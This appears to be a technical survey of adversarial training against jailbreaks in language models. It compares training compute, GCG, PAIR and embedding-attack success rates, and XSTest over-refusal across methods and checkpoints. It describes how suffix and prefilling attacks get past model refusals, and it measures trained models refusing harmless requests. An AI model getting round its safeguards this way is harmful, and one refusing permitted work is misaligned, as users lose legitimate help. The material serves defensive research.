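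Batching can explain most of this gap. The 512 swaps in a GCG round don't depend on each other, so a GPU can process many of them at once, loading the model's weights from memory once for the whole batch. The gradient steps in LAT and CAT must run one after another because each starts from the perturbation the previous step produced. With only a few harmful prompts per batch, much of the GPU's capacity may go unused during those steps.

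The extra compute needed for backward passes matters much less. Counting each backward pass as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb, lowers the compute ratio of one R2D2 attack to one CAT attack from 128.5 to 86.

Batching doesn't help by the same amount everywhere. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an R2D2 update has 276 times as many passes as a CAT update but takes 490 times as long, so the R2D2 passes were slower on average, possibly because a single A100 didn't have enough memory to test many swaps at once. They also list 3.2 seconds per update for both CAT and CAPO, although a CAPO update has five times as many passes. A trainer should time a few updates on the actual hardware before committing to a method.

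Yu and colleagues count 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes per example for R2D2, and 1.5 forward and 1 backward for ReFAT. They conclude that ReFAT uses 1,700 times fewer passes in total, but their counts give a ratio of about 1,030. The 1,700 figure matches the ratio of forward passes alone.

The extra half pass in ReFAT comes from recomputing the refusal direction, which takes 64 prompts every four updates. That averages 16 prompts per update, or half a pass per example at a batch size of 32. Gemma's batch size was 8, so its overhead would be two passes per example, although the paper lists 1.5 forward passes for Gemma too. One epoch over ReFAT's roughly 10,000 training examples still takes only about 25,000 forward and backward passes combined, around a ninth of CAT's total.

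### Training bills in hours and dollars

CAT's 780 updates take 3.2 seconds each, or about 42 minutes in total on one A100. *MIXAT* reports using much more compute to retrain CAT with the public code. Its compute figures for Zephyr 7B are below, with R2D2's hours taken from HarmBench.

| Method | Updates | GPU-hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,000 listed | 128 (A100) | $192 |
| CAT | 760 | 13.3 (A100) | $20 |
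| LAT | 100 | 1.7 (H200) | $8 |
| MixAT | 300 | 8 (A100) or 2.1 (H200) | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG samples | 300 | 16 (H200) | $80 |

The CAT run used about 63 GPU-seconds per update, 20 times the published 3.2. Part of the difference may come from splitting the work across two GPUs, which was necessary because the run needed 47 GB of memory and each A100 had 40 GB. The 42 minutes are therefore best treated as a lower limit. By the retrained model's figures, R2D2 uses only about ten times as much compute as CAT.

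MixAT costs less than CAT because it makes fewer updates, even though each update takes longer. A MixAT update ran for 48 seconds on the same two GPUs, compared with 32 for CAT. LAT cost the least in the table, but the researchers had trouble finding LAT settings that kept Zephyr both robust and useful.

Measured training times for the variant with GCG suffixes in 10% of the harmful prompts rose by a factor of 7.7 on Zephyr and Llama 3 8B, and 8.1 on Qwen2.5 14B. In one place, the paper mentions a fivefold increase, which these measurements don't support.

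The extra time also gives an independent estimate of GCG's speed. If MixAT kept CAT's eight harmful prompts per batch, its 300 updates included about 240 GCG suffixes, each with 100 rounds of search. The additional 14 hours on Zephyr come to about 2.1 seconds per round. This only roughly supports HarmBench's 2.4 seconds, because an H200 is faster than an A100, but it suggests that the R2D2 implementation timed by Xhonneux and colleagues was unusually slow.

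Reducing the inner attack's compute has limited value once training takes this little. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* estimates that eight attack steps account for about two-thirds of LAT's arithmetic, so even removing them entirely would reduce training compute at most threefold. Computing the attack on a copy of the model without 25% of its feed-forward neurons saved about 20% per update. Combining this with low-rank training saved 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. A 29.6% saving on CAT's 42 minutes would be about 12 minutes, less than it takes to test one behaviour with GCG.

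### Testing costs more than training

One GCG evaluation on HarmBench's 400 text behaviours takes 133 A100-hours. That is slightly more than R2D2's entire training run, ten times the compute used to train the retrained CAT model, and about 190 times CAT's published figure of 42 minutes. At the $1.50 per A100-hour implied by MixAT's estimates, the evaluation costs $200.

Testing takes more compute than training because it requires far more model calls. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives GCG's standard configuration as 500 rounds with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 queries for one suffix. Testing 400 behaviours therefore takes 102 million queries, while all of CAT's training takes 234,000 passes. Training can use short, weak attacks because it repeats them as the model changes, but a test needs a search strong enough that its failure is evidence of robustness.

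Testing only 40 behaviours, as the CAT and MixAT papers do, reduces the compute for GCG to about 13 A100-hours but makes the measured ASR less precise. For a measured ASR of 10%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 40 behaviours and 3 points with 400. A small sample can therefore show that a defence works, but not which of two good defences is better.

Developing a new method takes many times the compute of a single training run. Xhonneux and colleagues report at least 1,904 GPU-hours for all their experiments, on a mixture of V100s and A100s. They give no breakdown, but that is enough time for more than 2,700 CAT runs at 42 minutes each, so training the final models can account for only a small part of it. Running GCG on 40 behaviours for each of the 13 models in their main results would take about 173 A100-hours at HarmBench's speed for 7-billion-parameter models.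 AutoDAN, PAIR, the ablations and the search for good settings took additional compute.

Shorter attacks are one way to save compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) limits attacks to ten steps and reports 3 to 10 GPU-hours for GCG on 200 behaviours, using one L40S, a cheaper data-centre GPU. PAIR took 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour. A ten-step GCG search is useful for finding weak models early, but a model that withstands it may still fail against 500 steps.

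### Cheaper proxies for a full test

A proxy is useful if it ranks models in roughly the same order as a full attack, even if it breaks them less often. Beyer and colleagues tested plain requests, embedding attacks and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. They ran these proxies and their ensemble of six attacks on 300 requests.

| Test | H100 time per request | H100 time for 300 requests |
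|---|---|---|
| Six attacks | 1,731 seconds | 144 hours |
| Embedding attack | About 5 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Prefilling | 1 second | 5 minutes |
| Plain request | 1 second | 5 minutes |

Compliance with plain requests gave the most accurate ranking of the models, but it can't predict how often the full set of attacks will succeed. Most models complied with fewer than 5% of plain requests, and only the least robust complied with more. The other two proxies had a closer linear relationship with the success rate of the full set, so they are better for estimating how much models differ in robustness.

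Which method ranks models better also depends on the number of requests. Beyer and colleagues found that embedding attacks ranked models better with fewer than 50 requests, while plain requests ranked them better with 50 or more. A robust model complies so rarely that a small sample often contains no successful attacks. If the true success rate is 2%, the chance of seeing no successes is 45% with 40 requests and 0.2% with 300.

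Proxies can also help compare versions of the same model during training. Beyer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for between 1 and 300 steps with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests. All three proxies tracked the ensemble's success rate, and plain requests again gave the best ranking. The relationship may not hold for other attacks or for larger models, since most of the models studied have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

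A bigger concern is that adversarial training can improve a proxy score directly. *MIXAT* reports that the retrained CAT version of Zephyr and the MixAT version both refused all 40 plain requests, but at least one of the paper's attacks succeeded on 67.5% of behaviours for CAT and 15% for MixAT. Plain requests therefore did not reveal the difference in robustness. The score on an embedding attack has a similar weakness if the model was trained against that attack, since a good score may only show that training achieved its immediate goal.

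A low-compute screen for these defences should include at least one attack that training did not use. PAIR is a good candidate for models trained with CAT or LAT because it rewrites requests and needs far less compute than GCG. The budget below covers screening ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on HarmBench's 80 development behaviours, running full GCG searches on the two best, and testing the winner on the 320 held-out behaviours. The compute figure for PAIR comes from the ten-step runs in *Risk Under Pressure*.

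| Stage | Versions | Behaviours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests and embedding attacks | 10 | 80 | 1.3 (H100) |
| PAIR, ten steps | 10 | 80 | 2–4 (L40S) |
| GCG, full search | 2 | 80 | 53 (A100) |
| GCG, full search on held-out behaviours | 1 | 320 | 107 (A100) |

The total is about 165 GPU-hours, although the hours come from different GPUs and are only roughly comparable. Running GCG on all ten versions before the final test would take about 373 GPU-hours, so the screen cuts the compute by more than half. GCG accounts for nearly all of what remains. Training all ten versions would add about 7 A100-hours at CAT's published speed, or 133 at the speed of the retrained model.

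## Refusal of harmless requests and the choice of checkpoint

An ASR counts only answers to harmful requests, so a model that refuses every prompt gets a perfect score. A low ASR therefore means little without a check of how the model handles harmless requests. Mazeika and colleagues ran such a check with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on which a judge model grades the answers out of 10. Their R2D2 model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, which suggested that R2D2 had reduced the model's general ability only slightly.

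Xhonneux and colleagues tested the same model on simple commands such as "Tell me a story", and it refused more than half of them.

### Why standard benchmarks miss the refusals

A chat model normally receives each message inside a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer should begin. Safety tests use the template, but the multiple-choice tests MMLU and ARC usually run without it. Xhonneux and colleagues object that real chatbots use the template for harmless requests too. A model can refuse most requests in chat and still get a normal MMLU score when tested without the template.

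ARC's scoring also cannot detect refusals. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, so the model never writes a response in which it could refuse.

The table combines MMLU scores from *MIXAT* with the number of MMLU questions that each model refused in chat, which Xhonneux and colleagues counted.

| Model | MMLU, no template | MMLU, with template | Refused in chat, of 5,700 |
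|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 56.2% | 55.6% | 0 |
| R2D2 | 56.1% | 47.8% | 308 |
| Zephyr 7B + CAT | 54.8% | 55.2% | 217 |

R2D2's score drops by 8.3 points with the template, but the model looks undamaged without it. Refusals probably explain only part of the drop, since marking 5.4% of the questions wrong would lower the score of a model this accurate by about 3 points. The CAT model's score rose slightly even though it refused 3.8% of the questions, so using the template is not enough if the test doesn't detect refusals. The model has to write out its answers so that refusals can be counted.

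MT-Bench uses the template and grades written answers, but it did not reveal the problem because R2D2's refusals depend heavily on phrasing. The model refused to tell a story when ordered to, but agreed when asked politely. The comparison with Mistral 7B Instruct also favored R2D2. Zephyr is a closer match, and when Xhonneux and colleagues ran MT-Bench themselves, it scored 7.28 and R2D2 scored 5.74.

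### Forty commands and 250 safe prompts

To detect this kind of over-refusal, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands in the style of HarmBench, such as explaining how to bake a chocolate cake, and checked the answers by hand. R2D2 answered 42.5% of them. *MIXAT* reports 30% for the same released model, or five fewer commands. The original Zephyr answered all 40.

CAT did much better on most models. The Gemma and Mistral versions answered every command and the Llama 2 version answered 95%, but the Phi-3-Mini version answered only 65%. Its listed settings are identical to Gemma's, so settings that don't cause over-refusal in one model can cause it in another. CAPO raised the Phi-3-Mini figure to 90%.

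XSTest is harder, with 250 safe prompts such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. The next table gives *MIXAT*'s figures for compliance with both sets and for worst-case ASR on 40 harmful behaviours.

| Model and training | 40 commands answered | XSTest answered | Worst-case ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, none | 100% | 98.8% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 30.0% | 33.6% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 97.5% | 50.8% | 70.0% |
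| Zephyr 7B, LAT with KL penalty | 95.0% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, LAT with supervised loss | 45.0% | 38.4% | 52.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 97.5% | 74.0% | 15.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT with GCG samples | 92.5% | 56.4% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 100% | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 65.0% | 48.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT (released model) | 100% | 63.6% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 85.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
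| Llama 3 8B, MixAT with GCG samples | 92.5% | 47.6% | 15.0% |

R2D2 has the worst compliance in the table. Most of its successors answer nearly all of the plain commands, which are the easier test, but still refuse around half of XSTest. A larger model didn't help. On Qwen2.5 32B, XSTest compliance fell from 98.8% to 42.0% with CAT and 47.2% with MixAT. The Zephyr model trained with LAT and a KL penalty kept almost all its compliance, but at least one attack succeeded on nearly every behaviour.

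The ablations in *MIXAT* point to a possible cause of refusing harmless requests. Two Zephyr runs were trained only on paraphrased harmful requests, one with embedding perturbations and one without. Both answered about 94% of XSTest, while all the runs that included perturbed plain harmful requests answered between 41% and 86%. XSTest prompts are short and direct, so they look much more like plain harmful requests than like long persuasive paraphrases. Training on plain harmful requests helps the model refuse them, but it may also make the model refuse harmless requests that look similar.

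The random seed also has a large effect on over-refusal. Three MixAT runs that differed only in seed answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest, and all three had the same worst-case ASR of 12.5%. Each run takes little compute, about 8 A100-hours, so training several seeds and keeping the most compliant model is a practical way to reduce over-refusal.

### Comparing figures across studies

DAT models refuse harmless requests about as often as models trained with competing methods. On Llama 3 8B, Hu and colleagues measured XSTest compliance of 46.4% for both DAT and CAT, 44.4% for LAT and 45.6% for MixAT with GCG samples. On Qwen2.5 14B, the rates were 46.4% for DAT, 54.4% for CAT and 38.8% for MixAT with GCG samples.

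These numbers are on a different scale from those in *MIXAT*, although they look close. The original Llama 3 complies with 66.0% of XSTest in one study and 98.0% in the other. All the scores are multiples of 0.4%, so both studies evidently used the 250 safe prompts, and the gap probably comes from how they ran the model or what they counted as a refusal. Subtracting a constant would not correct for it, because the released LAT model scored 19 points lower in the study by Hu and colleagues than in *MIXAT*, while MixAT with GCG samples scored only 2 points lower. Scores can be compared safely only between models in the same study, including the model before training.

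The measured rate of over-refusal also depends on how refusals are counted. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety classifier is unsuitable for counting them, because it labels a refusal as safe even when the request was harmless. In a check on Gemma models, the classifier usually gave a lower over-refusal rate than phrase matching, which searches responses for refusal phrases. Phrase matching is a poor way to measure ASR, but it works reasonably well for over-refusal. The same paper cites a 2025 study in which phrase matching on XSTest came close to the judgements of three human annotators.

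Of the trained models that Hu and colleagues compared on Llama 3, the one with the circuit-breaker defence had the highest XSTest score, at 67.2%, but they note that its training data included XSTest. A trainer who adds XSTest prompts to the harmless data needs a different test afterwards to measure refusal of harmless requests.

### How general the problem is

Over-refusal also occurs in models trained against attacks other than GCG suffixes and embedding perturbations. *CHASE* (2026) trains a defender against attacks discovered by reinforcement learning, and that defender complies with 44.4% of XSTest. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on adversarial prompts raised its refusal rate on ordinary harmless prompts from 4.5% to 32–36%. On harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, the rate rose from about 20% to 74–84%. The paper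 attributes the increase to the adversarial data, not to LoRA fine-tuning as such. Ordinary conversations from UltraChat contain few requests that look like attacks, so the obvious remedy to try seems to be adding harmless requests that do.

Another experiment suggests that R2D2 need not cause as much over-refusal as the released model shows. Sheshadri and colleagues applied it to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, whereas the original R2D2 run started from a base model. Across three random seeds, the resulting models complied with an average of 93.8% of harmless requests, compared with 97.6% for the chat model before this training. GPT-4 wrote these requests to resemble the harmful ones in style, so the test is closer to the 40 commands than to XSTest.

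### R2D2 at different points in training

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed that second situation step by step in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*. They trained the base version of Mistral 7B with R2D2 for 500 updates, using the published pool settings but with LoRA. They trained another copy on UltraChat alone as a supervised baseline.

Lan and colleagues' implementation computes the away loss by applying $-\log(1-p)$ to each token separately, ignoring tokens whose probability is already below about 0.7%. It weights the away and toward losses at 0.5 each. R2D2's original code probably does the same, since Lan and colleagues followed HarmBench's training loop.

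They measured robustness with a fixed set of GCG suffixes, optimised once on a single source checkpoint and replayed on all the others. For three R2D2 checkpoints, they also regenerated GCG and AutoDAN attacks on 400 behaviours. To measure refusal of harmless requests, they ran XSTest, counting partial refusals as refusals, and a 60-prompt audit covering everyday help, reasoning, writing, extraction, coding and some XSTest prompts. Three annotators, who couldn't see which checkpoint had produced an answer, graded each answer as clearly helpful, partly helpful or useless.

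| Checkpoint | GCG, fixed set | GCG, regenerated | AutoDAN, regenerated | XSTest refused | Clearly helpful | At least partly helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, step 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| R2D2, step 100 | 0% | – | – | 100% | – | – |
| R2D2, step 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 15.0% | 63.3% |
| R2D2, step 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 86.7% |
| Supervised, step 50 | 50.5% | – | – | 6.4% | 23.3% | 93.3% |
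| Supervised, step 250 | 58.8% | – | – | 7.6% | 28.3% | 98.3% |
| Supervised, step 500 | 57.8% | – | – | 7.6% | 21.7% | 100% |

At step 50, the R2D2 model resists every attack but also refuses every harmless request. It already refused everything at step 30, the earliest checkpoint in the comparison. This is probably because one fixed refusal string is much easier to learn than conversation, so the toward loss takes effect first and the model needs hundreds of updates on the supervised loss to learn when to answer. As it learns to answer harmless requests, it also begins to answer harmful ones.

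Regenerated GCG attacks succeeded on 41.5% of behaviours at step 250, a checkpoint that might seem a reasonable compromise based only on its 3.5% ASR on the fixed set. The final R2D2 model was clearly better than the supervised fine-tuning baseline on the fixed set, with an ASR of 25.0% against 57.8%. Lan and colleagues did not regenerate attacks against the baseline, so it is not known how much better R2D2 would do in that test.

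In the audit, 15 of the final R2D2 model's 60 answers were clearly helpful, compared with 13 for the supervised baseline. Since both scored low, most of the weakness must come from the short LoRA run on a base model and not from the adversarial training. R2D2 did increase refusals. At step 500, the model still refused 8 of the 60 prompts, while the baseline refused none.

StrongREJECT scores also rose, from 12.6 to 26.4 out of 100 for R2D2 and from 21.7 to 46.5 for the baseline. The 12.6 comes from the checkpoint at step 30, which refused every harmless prompt. A model that refuses even harmless prompts should score close to zero, so some of the 12.6 is probably error by the judge.

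### What happens when the refusal direction is removed

Lan and colleagues also looked for a direction in the model's activations that controls refusal. As in ReFAT, they took the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They did this at several layers and token positions, and each difference was a candidate direction. They kept only the candidates whose removal barely changed the model's output on safe prompts (KL divergence of at most 0.10). From these, they chose the one with the strongest effect on whether the model's activations looked like those for harmful or harmless prompts.

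The best direction in the R2D2 model was at layer 23 or 24 of 32 up to step 100, and had moved to layer 0 by step 250. The effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions the differences span, stayed near 1.24 throughout, so robustness did not come from spreading refusal over more directions. By step 500, the directions had rotated by up to 43° in the R2D2 model and up to 53° in the less robust supervised baseline, so robustness did not come from a larger change to the model's internals either.

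They then removed either the chosen direction or the top three directions at its layer while the model generated its answers.

| R2D2 checkpoint | Removed | GCG, fixed set | XSTest refused | At least partly helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 250 | Nothing | 3.5% | 66.4% | 63.3% |
| Step 250 | One direction | 0.3% | 76.4% | 56.7% |
| Step 250 | Three directions | 0% | 98.8% | 25.0% |
| Step 500 | Nothing | 25.0% | 22.8% | 86.7% |
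| Step 500 | One direction | 0.3% | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Step 500 | Three directions | 0% | 96.8% | 38.3% |

Removing the directions made the model refuse more, whereas removing the usual refusal direction from a chat model makes it refuse less. The label "refusal direction" therefore fits these late checkpoints poorly. Lan and colleagues use the more cautious term "refusal-control carrier", and their score for how well the direction induces refusal fell from about 0.97 to 0.20 between the early and late checkpoints. They conclude that a small set of directions controls refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, so strengthening refusal of one kind also strengthens refusal of the other.

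With one direction removed, the step-500 model beat the unmodified step-250 checkpoint on all three measures in the table, a more promising result than that conclusion suggests. But this test used only the fixed set, and a change at the first layer could stop old suffixes from working. Without a regenerated attack, the result doesn't show that the model became more robust, and Lan and colleagues do not propose removing the direction as a defence.

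The ASRs before and after removal also seem to cover different sets of behaviours. A rate of 0.31%, the exact figure for one direction, is 1 success in 320, while 3.5% is 14 in 400. This difference could account for small changes, such as the baseline's drop from 57.8% to 56.6%, but not for the much larger drop from 25.0%.

Another test shows why counting refusals isn't enough. At step 50, removing three directions cut XSTest refusals from 100% to 0% and left the ASR at 0%, but the audit found that every answer was empty or nonsensical.

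### Why the retrained model is so much weaker than the original

Mazeika and colleagues reported a GCG ASR of 5.5% for their R2D2 model, compared with 61.3% for the retrained model at step 500. Both figures come from suffixes optimised against the model being tested, so the gap is not due to one test reusing fixed suffixes and the other generating new ones. Xhonneux and colleagues and *MIXAT* each tested the released model on 40 behaviours and found no GCG successes, so an error in the original measurement is unlikely.

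Part of the gap reflects a different balance between refusing and answering. The released model refuses 66.4% of XSTest according to *MIXAT*, the same share as the retrained model at step 250 and far more than the 22.8% at step 500. The fairer comparison is therefore 5.5% with 41.5%, though the two studies may count refusals differently. That still leaves a large difference, and several things could explain it:

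- The retrained model uses LoRA on the attention layers only, while the original appears to have updated all the weights. Its learning rate of 0.00002 is also a tenth of the one CAT uses with LoRA, so the adapter may have had too little capacity or too little training.
- The original may have trained for four times as long. HarmBench's published settings give 500 updates, but Xhonneux and colleagues and *MIXAT* both list 2,000.
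- Lan and colleagues do not name their chat template. The base model has none of its own, and a template that differs between training and testing could weaken the refusals.
- They do not give the number of search rounds for the regenerated attacks, and a longer search would succeed more often.

To test the first explanation, one could train the original recipe with and without LoRA, then attack both models with the same code. The 61.3% comes from one LoRA run, on one base model with one seed. The steps at which refusal falls and attacks start succeeding again could easily differ in another run, given how much XSTest scores varied between MixAT seeds. The early phase of low ASR and high refusal is more likely to recur, because any model that learns the refusal string before it learns to chat will pass through it.

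### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

A single combined score is a bad way to choose a checkpoint. Averaging XSTest compliance with the share of regenerated GCG attacks that fail gives 50% for the R2D2 checkpoint at step 50, which refuses everything, and 46% for the one at step 250. A better method is to set a minimum compliance rate first, then choose the checkpoint with the lowest ASR among those that meet it.

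1. Run the harmless tests on the model before adversarial training, or on a supervised baseline if training starts from a base model. Use the chat template and let the model write full answers. Set the minimum relative to this result, before looking at any ASR.
2. Save checkpoints often. Lan and colleagues saved one every five updates.
3. Run plain harmless commands and half of XSTest on each candidate, and drop those below the minimum. At the speed Beyer and colleagues measured for plain requests, this takes about three minutes per checkpoint on an H100.
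4. Read a few dozen answers from each remaining checkpoint to catch empty, nonsensical or evasive ones.
5. Use a fixed attack set only to discard checkpoints that are obviously weak. Regenerate GCG on the best two or three, along with one attack that training did not use, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest worst-case ASR.
6. Test the winner on harmful behaviours and XSTest prompts that played no part in the choice. With 125 prompts and compliance around 75%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so small differences don't matter.

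If no checkpoint passes, scaling the adapter is the option that takes the least compute, because it needs no retraining. *MIXAT* multiplied the trained LoRA weights by factors from 0 to 1.5. Factors between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, while factors above 1 caused much more over-refusal. The next options to try are new seeds, a stronger KL penalty and harmless training prompts that resemble attacks.

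If the minimum compliance on XSTest is set at 70%, step 500 is the only R2D2 checkpoint in the study by Lan and colleagues that would be tested with a regenerated attack, and its attack success rate of 61.3% would rule it out. Testing checkpoints between steps 250 and 500 probably wouldn't help, because GCG already succeeds on 41.5% of behaviours at step 250. It would be sensible to discard the run and change the training.

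## Attack success rates under suffix attacks, by model family

It is hard to judge a defence from its GCG success rate without comparable figures for other models. HarmBench is still the widest comparison here. Mazeika and colleagues published it in early 2024 and tested 33 models with the same judge and output length, but those models are now old. Later studies cover newer models and more defences, but they use smaller samples and different judges.

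### HarmBench's rates in early 2024

The table gives attack success rates over all 400 text behaviours.

| Model | Plain request | GCG | Transferred GCG | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.8% | 32.5% | 19.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.8% | 30.0% | 16.4% | 16.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.8% | 37.5% | 22.1% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 24.3% | 65.5% | 60.8% | 56.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 19.8% | 67.0% | 54.9% | 41.8% |
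| Baichuan 2 7B | 18.8% | 61.5% | 46.4% | 48.3% |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 19.3% | 62.3% | 45.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 13.0% | 59.2% | 38.3% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 16.5% | 62.9% | 38.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen 72B | 18.3% | – | 36.2% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 46.3% | 69.8% | 64.5% | 62.7% |
| Zephyr 7B | 65.8% | 69.5% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Zephyr 7B + R2D2 | 14.2% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 5.5% |

Direct GCG optimises a separate suffix for each request against the model under test. Transferred GCG optimises shared suffixes against four models at once, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and then tests them on every model. The figures for those four models in the transfer column therefore do not measure transfer.

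The plain-request column shows how often each model complies without a suffix. Zephyr complies with 65.8% of plain requests, and GCG raises this by less than four percentage points. Llama 2 7B complies with almost none, and GCG raises its rate to 32.5%. A high GCG rate can therefore mean that the suffix overcomes the model's refusals or that the model often complies even without a suffix.

Testing with a weak attack also overstates robustness more for robust models than for vulnerable ones. AutoPrompt's success rate is about nine tenths of GCG's on Mistral and Zephyr but less than half of GCG's on Llama 2 7B. A well-defended model tested only with AutoPrompt or transferred suffixes will probably look safer than it is.

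### Why family matters more than size

Mazeika and colleagues used four attacks to compare models from six families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found no correlation between size and robustness within a family but large differences between families. Under the GCG attack, success rates for Llama 2's three sizes range only from 30.0% to 37.5%, a difference of 7.5 points with a margin of error of about 6.5. Success rates for the 7-billion-parameter models, excluding R2D2, range from 32.5% to 69.8%.

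Models with the same pretrained weights can differ widely in attack success rate, so the word "family", which suggests those weights, is slightly misleading. HarmBench's Vicuna 7B (version 1.5) is a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, so it differs from Llama 2 7B Chat only in its later training. On standard behaviours, GCG succeeds on 90.0% of requests to Vicuna and 34.5% of those to Llama 2. Meta had trained its chat models against several rounds of manual red-teaming. Zephyr and R2D2 are a similar pair, since both start from Mistral 7B.

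There is less evidence on the effect of model size than on the effect of training. Llama 2 70B is the only model above 14 billion parameters that HarmBench attacked with direct GCG. Copyright behaviours also make models of different sizes harder to compare, because a small model may fail to reproduce a protected text that a larger one has memorised. GCG's success rate on these behaviours rises from 3% on Llama 2 7B to 10% on Llama 2 70B, which accounts for 1.75 points of the 5-point rise in the overall rate.

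Consistent with this finding, *MIXAT* later reported that GCG succeeded on 70% of behaviours for both Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B before any adversarial training.

### What R2D2's 5.5% consists of

R2D2's overall attack success rate is an average of three very different results. The next table lists each one, along with the rates for plain requests, and includes Zephyr for comparison.

| Behaviours | Number | R2D2, plain | R2D2, GCG | Zephyr, plain | Zephyr, GCG |
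|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | 1% | 0% | 83% | 90.5% |
| Contextual | 100 | 48% | 21% | 86% | 90% |
| Copyright | 100 | 7% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| All | 400 | 14.2% | 5.5% | 65.8% | 69.5% |

GCG never succeeded on a standard behaviour. Of its 22 successes, 21 were on contextual behaviours, which come with a background passage. (The running text of the HarmBench paper gives 5.9% for R2D2, which matches neither the 5.5% for all behaviours nor the 6.3% for the held-out ones.)

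R2D2 complied with 48% of contextual requests sent without an attack, and with 21% when an optimised suffix was added. All seven suffix attacks in HarmBench succeeded less often against R2D2 than plain requests did. An attacker who could use either plain requests or suffixes would succeed on at least 14.2% of behaviours overall and at least 48% of the contextual ones, so the 5.5% figure understates the model's weakness even to someone who only sends plain requests.

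This may be because every harmful request in R2D2's training pool carried a suffix and the UltraChat conversations did not. The model could lower its loss partly by treating gibberish at the end of a prompt as a sign that it should refuse. Adding random or optimised suffixes to harmless requests would test this, because a model that relies on the suffix would refuse more of them. In a smaller result consistent with this explanation, *MIXAT* reports that R2D2 complied with three of 40 plain requests and none of the same requests with a GCG suffix.

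Evaluations of models trained on suffixes should therefore report the attack success rate on plain requests beside the rate under GCG. They should also separate results by type of behaviour, because a test on standard behaviours alone would have missed nearly all of R2D2's failures.

### Results for the cheaper methods

Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT and CAPO on 40 HarmBench behaviours with HarmBench's judge. These are their GCG success rates:

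| Model | Before | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | – |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 5% | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 5% | – |

The paper's table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and list of settings treat it as a CAT model. R2D2 scored 0% in the same test.

CAT lowered the rate on every model, including Llama 2, which had the strongest safety training of the HarmBench families above. Mistral kept the highest rate. CAT used a smaller perturbation radius for Mistral (0.05) than for Zephyr (0.075), so the difference between these two descendants of Mistral 7B could come from the CAT settings as well as from their earlier training.

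*MIXAT* used the same judge and also 40 behaviours, all from outside the copyright category. It retrained CAT and LAT with their public code, and gives LAT with the KL penalty:

| Model | Before | CAT | LAT | MixAT | MixAT with GCG samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 37.5% | – | 40% | – |
| Zephyr 7B | 85% | 12.5% | 45% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
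| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 20% | – | 5% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 5% | 27.5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 12.5% | – | 7.5% | – |

Mistral is again the hardest model to protect. The two Qwen models end up about equally robust, so more than doubling the model's size did not noticeably weaken the method.

Attack success rates in the LAT column depend heavily on the training run. In the same test, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri's team released and 17.5% of the time (seven out of 40) against the retrained version. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.01). Different settings, different training data or an undocumented step could explain it.

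Other studies measured different things, including two from 2026. The last column of this table matters as much as the numbers.

| Model | Training | Before | After | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | R2D2 | 16.8% | 0.7% | StrongREJECT judge, three training seeds |
| Llama 2 7B | Embedding perturbations | 16.8% | 1.9% | As above |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT with embedding perturbations | 19.7% | 0.9% | As above |
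| Llama 3 8B | ReFAT | 28.3% | 13.3% | "Before" is training on the same data without feature removal |
| Mistral 7B | ReFAT | 57.5% | 16.6% | As above |
| Gemma | ReFAT | 54.7% | 11.6% | As above |
| Llama 3 8B | DAT (2026) | 39% | 8% | 100 JailbreakBench behaviours |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Targeted LAT (2026) | 49.9 | 6.9 | Average StrongREJECT score out of 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DAT (2026) | 49.9 | 4.0 | As above |

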